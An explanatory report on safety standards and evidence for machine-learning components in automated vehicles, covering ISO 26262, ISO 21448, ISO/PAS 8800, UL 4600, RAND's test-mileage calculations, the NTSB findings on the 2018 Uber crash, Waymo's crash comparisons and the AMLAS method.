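ISO published ISO 26262, its safety standard for the electronics and software in cars, in 2011 and revised it in 2018. Engineers analyse the hazards and give each an integrity level, from ASIL A to ASIL D. The level depends on how serious the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could keep control. Every safety requirement that follows from a hazard inherits the hazard's level.

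Part 6, on software, contains tables of techniques with a rating for each level. Graceful degradation, in which a system continues with reduced functions after a failure, is "recommended" at ASIL A and B and "highly recommended" at C and D.

The standard assumes that the specification is safe and deals only with departures from it. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with potholes. If the specification doesn't require an automated car to slow down for bad road surfaces, then hitting a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, and the analysis will not produce a requirement to prevent it.

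### Which techniques work for a network

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, assessed how well Part 6 fits machine learning. They counted 75 software techniques, of which 34 apply to individual components and the rest to the architecture that connects them. They assumed developers would use machine learning only inside components and connect these with ordinary code, so they focused on the 34 component techniques and sorted them into three groups.

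| Result | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applies unchanged | Deliberately injecting faults | Testers can break a network's connections or change its weights at random |
| Applies if adapted | Walking through the code with reviewers | Reviewers cannot read the weights as they read code |
| Does not apply | Never using one variable name for two things | A trained model has no equivalent |

Roughly 14 of the 34 techniques (about 40%) did not apply at all. Many of the highly recommended techniques did apply, but mostly those for the lower ASILs, so the standard offered the least help at the higher ASILs, where a failure would do the most harm.

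The count treats all techniques as equally useful, but researchers disagree about some of them. Salay and colleagues accepted boundary-value analysis, in which testers try inputs on either side of a limit, such as 29 and 31 km/h for a function that must switch on at 30. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, argued that this method does not work for machine learning. A tester can run a network on any image, but nobody can say where the boundary lies between images that contain a pedestrian and images that do not.

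Salay and colleagues also thought that perception functions, such as recognising pedestrians, might be impossible to specify fully. They proposed that developers write partial specifications where they could, such as a rule that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, and add redundancy or a safety envelope at high ASILs. They also suggested that the standard state the purpose of each technique, so that developers could achieve that purpose in another way. For instance, the ban on reusing variable names exists to make code clearer to reviewers.

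They advised against end-to-end networks, which turn camera images directly into steering commands. Such a network has no separate components to assess, and any internal structure that engineers find in it may change when they retrain it. A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), went through Part 6 requirement by requirement and adapted it for networks that learn from labelled examples.

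### Harm without a fault

Werling and colleagues illustrate a limit of ISO 26262 with a requirement that a car detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within a metre. Under the standard, developers are expected to correct every error they find. No current perception system can meet the pedestrian requirement every time. However often developers improve a system, some new combination of light, weather and clothing will make it fail, even though the camera, computer and code may all be working as designed.

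ISO responded with ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It first appeared in 2019 as a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO uses for guidance that is not yet a full standard. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that this version covered driver assistance only up to Level 2, where the driver must still watch the road. The full standard, ISO (2022), covers all levels of automation and names machine learning as a technology to which its concerns apply.

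ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm "caused by malfunctioning ...". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that ISO 21448 keeps ISO 26262's definitions of risk and safety but defines a hazard in terms of the vehicle's dangerous behaviour, whatever its cause.

The cause is now a functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the specification or a limit on performance. It has no effect until a triggering condition activates it. For a network that sometimes misses objects, *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives bad weather and an object's unusual appearance as triggering conditions. The car then fails to brake and a collision follows, unless something prevents it, such as the vehicle in front moving away.

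### A stopped car on a bend

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. For example, suppose a car's automatic emergency braking activates only when its radar detects an object and its camera network recognises the object as a vehicle. Requiring both makes unnecessary braking less likely, but it also means the car will not brake if either sensor misses a real vehicle. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) identifies both braking for a false object and failing to stop in time as hazards.

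*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes a radar whose field of view is too narrow for curved roads. If a stopped vehicle is d metres ahead along a bend of radius R, it appears at an angle of d/2R radians from straight ahead. A radar that sees 5° (0.087 radians) to each side therefore detects it only when:

d ≤ 2R × 0.087

Suppose that the car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s². It needs this distance to stop:

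20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 43 m

On a bend with a radius of 400 metres, the radar detects the stopped vehicle at 70 metres and the car stops in time. On a bend with a radius of 200 metres, the radar detects the vehicle at 35 metres and the car hits it at about 36 km/h.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A stopped car on a straight road or a 400-metre bend | A stopped car on a 200-metre bend |
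| **Unknown** | A stopped car in an untested colour, which the network happens to recognise | A stopped trailer carrying a boat, which the network does not recognise and nobody has thought to test |

Engineers can deal with the 200-metre bend by widening the radar's view to a little over 6° on each side or by limiting the speed on such bends to about 63 km/h. Once they have tested the change, the scenario counts as known and not hazardous.

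The trailer is harder because the developers must first discover it through long test drives or simulation. They can then add pictures of loaded trailers to the training data, but Morikawa and Matsubara warn that developers must revalidate the whole system after any retraining. Fixing one known hazard this way can therefore cast doubt on scenarios the developers had already cleared, more than widening the radar's view would.

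Nobody can show that no unknown hazardous scenarios remain. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that developers evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly but have to use statistical testing to argue that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. For a demanding target, this again requires the enormous test distances that make testing alone impractical.

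### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO 21448 helps engineers discover that a network misses trailers, but it was not written as a guide to building the network. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), numbered ISO/PAS 8800, provides that guidance. It extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 for their insufficiencies, and includes an analysis of where ISO 26262 does not fit machine learning. Its scope is wider than that of ISO 21448. For example, it covers an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance, even though such a controller does not have to interpret the car's surroundings.

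Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the document to a network that detects stop signs. Hawkins, of the University of York, sits on the British committee that mirrors the ISO group responsible for it. The work starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, which comes from the vehicle's safety analysis. Hawkins then derives requirements for the network:

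- It must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no sign, it must correctly report none in more than 99% of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Developers cannot train a network directly to meet a requirement expressed as a distance in metres, so Hawkins translates the three requirements into one score, mean average precision, that combines missed signs, false signs and position errors. The network must score at least 0.90, including in specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction. The developer must justify that a network with this score meets the original requirements.

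That justification is difficult. At 50 km/h, a camera that takes 30 frames a second records about 170 frames over the last 80 metres before a sign. If the network misses 5% of frames at random, it misses each sign in about nine frames, which hardly matters. But if the 95% is an average over all signs, a network could also reach it by detecting 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and the twentieth in none. Kurd and Kelly's objection to average test scores applies here too.

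**The dataset lifecycle.** ISO/PAS 8800 treats data much as older standards treat software. Developers write requirements for a dataset, design and build it, check it, and maintain it after the car is on sale. They analyse how gaps in the data could lead to a violation of a safety requirement. In Hawkins's example, the images come from German roads but the car is for British ones, so the developers remove signs that Britain does not use. They also train the people who label the images to draw boxes around partly hidden signs.

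One requirement is that the data include examples of every viable combination of conditions. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage, which gives up to 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations for each type of sign. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 types, an average of about 1,200 per type, so it could not cover every combination even if the images were perfectly distributed. Some combinations will not be viable, and the developers fill gaps with artificial images of fog, glare and rain. They then need evidence that artificial fog affects the network as real fog does.

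Writing down these conditions partly resolves the disagreement over boundary-value analysis, which ISO/PAS 8800 includes among its testing methods. Although a picture has no clear boundary between "sign" and "no sign", testers can increase fog along a scale until the network fails. In Hawkins's example, people who did not develop the network prepare the final test data. The chosen network's score stays above 0.90 until artificial haze reaches half its maximum strength.

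Under ISO/PAS 8800, the requirements, data and test results become evidence in an assurance argument. UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles, had already adopted this practice. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that the argument in ISO/PAS 8800 spans the system's whole life. After release, the manufacturer collects data from the road, evaluates new risks and periodically reassesses the argument. It might therefore add a case such as a stopped trailer to the training data years after the car went on sale. A retrained model has to go through validation and approval again before it reaches customers.

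### The industrial counterpart

For industry, ISO and IEC addressed the gap in IEC 61508 with the technical report TR 5469. The report classifies AI by how a system uses it and by how well existing methods can assure its safety. Its text is identical to that of the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
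| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but only in a role such as diagnosis |
| B1, B2 | A tool for developing the system, with (B1) or without (B2) automated decisions |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Separated from the safety function so that it cannot affect it |

The report also defines three technology classes. Developers can assure Class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra verification. For Class III, nobody knew of sufficient methods when the report appeared, so the report gives no way to use such technology at levels A to C. Parts of one component can fall into different classes. The software library that runs a neural network may be in Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be in Class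 II or III.

The report allows systems to keep learning in service only at level D. York's constrained network could keep adjusting its rules while controlling an engine, so it would not qualify for that role, even if engineers had set its limits carefully.

The boundary between Class II and Class III is less clear. An obstacle detector belongs in Class II if developers can identify methods that reduce its risk sufficiently, but the assessment itself is meant to determine whether they have. Two companies could reasonably put the same detector in different classes. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on the report's ideas but does not use its classes.

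TR 5469 contains no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO and IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024. Voting and comments on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026.

*A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* (Wäschle, Thaler and colleagues, 2022) reported that a third edition of ISO 26262 would address AI. In October 2025, ISO marked ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), for revision. It also lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision.

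| Document | Main concern | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262:2018 | Faults | Current, third edition in preparation |
| ISO 21448:2022 | Insufficient specification or performance | Current, to be revised |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | AI in road vehicles | Current, to be revised |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | AI in safety functions generally | Current |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Requirements, guidance and examples to follow TR 5469 | In development |

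### Activities without thresholds

A developer could carry out all the activities in these documents and still not know whether a network is good enough. ISO 21448 requires a criterion for acceptable risk, but its example is "one accident per X km", with no value for X. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) found that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but gives no threshold values. The 95% and the 0.90 in the stop-sign example are Hawkins's figures.

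Some of the activities are also vague. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) considers language models in vehicles, where a slow answer could delay steering, and finds the solutions in ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 incomplete for such models. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment (making a system's behaviour match human values). One of its suggestions is an "ethical framework", and the paper turns to other literature for a way to build one.

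According to the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, the committee considered it impossible to set detailed requirements for the process or the product because uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly. It instead set out principles for an argument specific to each project. TR 5469 takes a similar approach, with thresholds that have to fit a general criterion such as reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable.

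A single pass mark would not suit every vehicle. A score of 0.90 might be enough for a slow shuttle that also has a map of every stop sign, but far too low for a fast car that relies on one camera. In *Safety under uncertainty*, a keynote on the automotive standards, Burton (2024) asked a more basic question: what, if anything, do popular machine-learning metrics contribute to a safety argument?

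But the reply does not answer the objection from Werling and colleagues, who want a method for calculating the threshold. ISO 21448 suggests dividing a risk target for the whole vehicle into targets for its components, but is vague about how. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has done this. At Level 2, developers can often avoid the problem. A simple limiter stops a lane-keeping system from steering violently, the driver corrects its milder mistakes, and developers can test the whole car against a target such as one failure in 1,000 hours. At Level 3, the driver may look away from the road, so the perception system has to meet much stricter targets.

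Werling and colleagues describe the method that BMW used for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified example, a car has a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar, and brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians. Allowing for the limited data, the estimated miss rates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is:

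p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Black-box testing of the whole car would need about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, or 100 times as much data. Engineers can also run the calculation in reverse, starting from a target for the car to work out how often each sensor can be allowed to fail.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If fog hides one pedestrian in 1,000 from both the camera and the lidar, the car will miss at least one in 1,000, about 90 times the calculated rate. BMW's framework therefore includes a separate analysis of how the sensors' failures depend on each other.

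## Driverless taxis: from test miles to safety cases

A driverless taxi can't hand control back to a person in the driving seat, as a car with a Level 3 system can, so its developer must show that it drives safely by itself. The most direct evidence would be a long test drive with few crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American policy research institute, calculated how long that drive would have to be.

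### The RAND calculation

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. The formula for failure-free hours, 3 divided by the target failure rate, works for miles too. For 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, the required distance without a single death is:

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would cover 21.9 million miles a year and need about 12.5 years. Google, which then had the best-known test programme, had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

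This is the best case, because it assumes nobody dies. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to show that it is safer than human drivers. Suppose that its true death rate is 20% below the human rate, H. After n miles, the upper end of the estimate has to fall below H:

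0.8H + 1.645 × √(0.8H/n) < H

Solving for n gives about 5 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this calculation, like similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, uses the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection matters little at 5 billion miles, where the calculation predicts more than 40 deaths, but it matters much more for a real fleet that has had only one or two deaths.

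The results showed that test driving could not prove, before release, that a driverless car would kill no more people than human drivers do. Such proof was still possible for injuries. Police reports record 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough. The calculation assumes that the car stays the same throughout, but developers change their software constantly.

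### The Uber crash

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that public backlash after an early crash could stop the industry. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. Uber suspended its road tests the next day.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct what the software did.

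| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two paths above | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
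| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The sensors detected the woman when she was about 350 feet away, and the car tracked her until the impact. But whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Without that history, the object seemed to be standing still, so each new label erased the evidence that she was crossing. The software also assigned no likely destination to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could use only their movement to predict that they would cross, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians, but it never classified the woman as one.

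The car could have stopped in time if it had correctly predicted her path when it first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. It was then about 50 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's braking limits.

Those limits were a maximum deceleration of 7 m/s² and a cap on how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a crash required more than this, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added the delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. After that second, the car braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise it slowed gently, even though braking at the permitted maximum would have cut its speed by about 16 mph every second. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving.

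This left the operator as the main protection. She was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. The group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it had cut crews from two people per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Managers seldom checked the cabin videos. In the year before the crash they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings.

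Uber knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks. Its training course taught operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they encountered such pedestrians routinely. But the software's design made little allowance for them. Much of the failure was therefore in ordinary engineering, and a better image network would have hidden the problem without fixing it.

### UL 4600

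The American standards organisation UL published UL 4600 in April 2020 and further editions in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 edition added material on driverless trucks. The standard is voluntary and covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it would not have applied directly to Uber's test car, but it does address the kind of gap that the NTSB found.

The central requirement of UL 4600 is a safety case for the whole vehicle, including its learned components, its maintenance and the people who support it. The standard lists many topics that the argument must cover, including mistakes developers have made before, but it prescribes no particular design, test or number of miles. A developer writing such a case for Uber's car would have had to claim, with evidence, that the car avoids pedestrians away from crosswalks. Without that evidence, the developer would have had to change the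 software or keep the car off roads where people cross that way.

An assessor independent of the developers then checks whether the argument is complete and the evidence supports it. The assessor does not repeat the engineering or set the acceptable level of risk. As with ISO/PAS 8800, a company can satisfy the standard with a weak safety target if it can defend that target.

The standard's third main element is the safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold tied to a claim in the safety case. Suppose the claim is that the car passes within a metre of a pedestrian no more than once in 100,000 miles. If the fleet records five such passes in its first 100,000 miles, the claim is almost certainly false. The developer must find out why and repair the argument, even though nobody was hurt. Indicators like this give a warning long before there are enough crashes to analyse. At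 Uber, the share of operators caught using their phones could have been a safety performance indicator.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo began as Google's self-driving project and opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. According to *Waymo Safety Methodology*, an outside summary of the company's publications, Waymo set out its approach to safety cases in a 2023 white paper. The white paper also introduced a "Case Credibility Assessment", a review of whether the safety case should be believed.

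Waymo states the top claim of its safety case as the "absence of unreasonable risk", and argues for each new version of its software or hardware in these steps:

1. Engineers divide the possible hazards into those of the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and its daily operation. A failed steering motor, a late reaction to a cyclist and a stranded taxi would fall into different groups.
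2. They set acceptance criteria for the candidate version.
3. They test it against the criteria, using several methods because no single one covers every hazard.
4. The company reviews the results and decides whether to release the version.
5. After release, crash data show whether the process has been producing safe versions.

Waymo has published its acceptance criteria in a paper, but the company both sets the criteria and decides whether it has met them. Independent auditors have examined parts of its operation, including the remote staff who advise its taxis in confusing situations.

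Crash data come last because they accumulate too slowly for the company to rely on them when approving a release. Waymo's taxis have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If a new version doubled that rate, it would have about four injury crashes in its first 3 million miles instead of two. But a version that was no worse would also have four or more about one time in seven. The company therefore pools the crashes of all its versions. The pooled record is evidence about Waymo's process, so evidence about the newest version has to come mostly from tests.

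### Testing by scenario

Most miles on a road are uneventful. Scenario-based testing saves effort by going straight to the difficult moments, in simulation or on a closed track. To turn the results into a crash rate, engineers multiply how often each scenario occurs by the chance of a crash when it does:

crashes per mile = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once every 10,000 miles, and the car hits the pedestrian in 2 of 1,000 simulated versions of this event. The scenario then contributes 10⁻⁴ × 0.002 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per mile, or one every 5 million miles. A fleet would have to drive tens of millions of miles to observe a few such crashes on the road. The estimated total across a list of scenarios is too low if the list omits a scenario or the simulated pedestrians behave more predictably than real ones.

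Engineers can also replay real crashes in simulation. After the Tempe crash, Uber ran a later version of its software through a simulation of the same events. The new version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is good evidence that Uber had corrected the known fault, but it doesn't show whether the software had other, undiscovered faults.

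Outside testers can use the same methods. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. The system showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills they examined. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver, and the tests revealed previously unknown dangerous scenarios. A driver this poor is easy to identify, but a system as good as a human would crash only about once in 330,000 miles, so the simulator would have to run far more miles and model much rarer events accurately.

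When its taxis had driven only 1 million miles without a human driver, Waymo (2023) presented their two police-reportable collisions alongside collision-avoidance tests and reconstructions of fatal crashes. In the collision-avoidance tests, the company compares its software with a model of a human driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. Few drivers are always in that state, so this is a harder standard than the average driver.

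### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to RAND's figure of 275 million. But RAND's figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately. Instead, the company compares three more frequent outcomes with a human benchmark.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
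|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals in the table come from a calculation that treats the human rate as exact. For serious crashes, Waymo reports a reduction of 95%, or 55 crashes. That implies about 58 crashes for human drivers over the same distance and three for Waymo. A count of three is consistent with a long-run average from about 0.6 to 8.8, which is about 1% to 15% of 58, so the reduction is between 85% and 99%. The exact size of the reduction is uncertain, but chance alone can't explain it.

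The human benchmark requires more judgement than the arithmetic does. Waymo starts with police records and traffic volumes from the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, since crowded streets have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate, because drivers don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, whereas companies must report theirs to the federal regulator. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

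The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, handled the reporting problem differently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They judged that 159 would have been reported, 64 of which involved Waymo taxis with no human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval: 60% to 75%).

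The IIHS study found an 81% reduction in crashes with injuries, almost the same as Waymo's figure, even though Waymo's injury crash rate for human drivers is two and a half times the IIHS rate. Each study adjusted its human and Waymo rates consistently, so the difference largely cancelled out. It cancelled out less in San Francisco, where Waymo's human benchmark is more than five times as high as the IIHS one. Waymo calculates 90% fewer injury crashes there, while the IIHS rates imply about 76% fewer.

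The overall figure also hides differences between types of crash. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's taxis ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. The taxis were also hit from behind 40% less often, but that reduction could be due to chance. The sample contained three crashes with cyclists, which is consistent with a rate anywhere from 62% below the human rate to almost four times that rate. Waymo's newer, larger data set has nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with the benchmark's prediction of 65.

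Nobody can make the same calculation for other companies because, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out, they must report crashes but not miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which needs no mileage, but a company's cars could have an ordinary mix and still crash far too often.

### The critics and the company's replies

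**Fatal crashes.** The IIHS sample contained no deaths, but it was too small for this to be strong evidence. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with about a one-in-three chance of none. Over 271.3 million miles the expected number is about six, so the comparison still depends on very few crashes. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough for a separate result on deaths.

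Waymo cites simulations based on its reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second result is more informative, because any driver who obeys the rules would prevent many of the crashes that speeding or drunk drivers cause. Both results depend on how accurately the simulation represents the other road users.

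Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human standard for driverless taxis "way too low", and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026) raised a similar concern. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average does not make a taxi "safe", but they defend the average as a useful baseline.

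Waymo replies that comparing its taxis with the average driver shows what happens when they replace the driving that people actually do. Nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. A study with the insurer Swiss Re found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars. This suggests that newer safety equipment explains little of the gap, but it does not show how Waymo compares with a careful driver.

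**Empty taxis.** A crash can injure fewer people when the taxi is empty. Of the 64 Waymo taxis in the IIHS sample, 31 were empty. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's taxis now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. Waymo answers that its count includes people outside the taxi, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes, so empty taxis can explain only a small part of the drop in injury crashes.

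Waymo has recalled almost 3,900 taxis because they could drive into construction zones on freeways, according to TechSpot. The published comparison could not have revealed this hazard because it covers only surface streets. Analysts also caution that the data come entirely from urban roads mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026). Waymo says it will report freeway data separately once it has driven enough freeway miles. Until then, the case for freeway driving rests on the company's own tests and reviews.

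A low crash rate also does not protect a company from a single badly handled event. In October 2023 a taxi belonging to Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her along the road. Cruise stopped driverless operation that month.

Waymo also argues against waiting for better evidence, citing a RAND study which found that releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting for near-perfect ones. That argument works only if the developer can tell when its cars have become slightly safer, which Kalra and Paddock found impractical to show in advance for deaths.

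### The law in late 2026

The United Nations writes vehicle rules that many countries adopt. Its Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways while the driver does something else. It requires the manufacturer to have a safety management system, meaning defined responsibilities and procedures for finding and controlling risks. Uber's test programme had no such system. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed the text of much broader rules for automated driving. These require a safety management system, a safety case, tests, and monitoring of vehicles in service. One version is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and another for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

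Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in 2024. It requires safety principles under which self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Waymo, which plans to operate in London, used a less strict benchmark in its crash comparison, the average driver. Under the Act, a company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and a vehicle with nobody in charge on board also needs a licensed operator. The Act leaves the detailed evidence to regulations. It does not itself require a safety case, although the Law Commissions recommended one in the review that led to the Act. The government plans to bring the full system into effect in the second half of 2027 and to allow earlier pilot services by permit.

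The United States has moved more slowly. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), make companies submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads. NHTSA (2020) replied, but the assessments remained voluntary. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes, and the data for the Waymo comparisons come from those reports.

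In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary national programme in which independent assessors would examine a company's safety case and safety management system. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, would make a safety case compulsory for manufacturers of automated vehicles. Neither proposal would introduce the kind of pre-sale approval that Britain and other countries use.

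## AMLAS and the safety argument for a learned component

A safety case for a driverless car has to include an argument that each of the car's neural networks is good enough for its job. UL 4600 requires this argument but lets developers decide how to build it. In February 2021 the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building one. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages and outlines the safety argument for each. Lloyd's Register Foundation, the charity that owns Lloyd's Register, helped fund it.

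York's 2003 criteria required evidence about a neural network's internal workings, down to individual neurons. AMLAS can be used for a network whose internal workings nobody can interpret, and relies on evidence about its requirements, data and test results. AMLAS is mainly for offline learning from labelled examples.

### The six stages

| Stage | What goes in | Evidence that comes out | Claim it supports |
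|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The system's safety requirements, and descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | The component's share of the safety requirements | The component meets its share in the defined surroundings |
| 2. Safety requirements | The component's share | Measurable requirements on the model, checked by experts or in simulation | The measurable requirements preserve the intent of the originals |
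| 3. Data | The measurable requirements | Data requirements, three datasets, a log of how the team made them, and validation results | The data is sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Model learning | The requirements, development data and internal test data | The model, a log of design decisions, and internal test results | The team developed the model in a suitable way |
| 5. Verification | The requirements, the model and separate verification data | Independent test results, and mathematical proofs where possible | The model meets each requirement on inputs it has not seen |
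| 6. Deployment | The model, the system's safety requirements and a set of operational scenarios | Results from testing the whole system, and a log of expected errors | The component still meets its share once it is part of the system |

Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation with blanks for the details of the project. The developer fills in the blanks and attaches the evidence. Together, the completed patterns form one argument. Its main line runs from the claim in stage 1, through the measurable requirements, to the test results. The arguments about data and training give reasons to trust that main line. The overall argument therefore relies mainly on product evidence and uses process evidence as support, as Alexander and colleagues had recommended for adaptive systems in 2007.

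The first pattern assumes that the engineers gave the component the right requirements. The argument is therefore only as good as the hazard analysis behind it, as with York's constrained network.

In stage 3, the data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure as an example of poor balance, because 93.6% of its training data came from men. The people who collect the verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and they hide this data from the developers. Otherwise the developers could train the model to handle those particular examples without correcting the underlying weakness.

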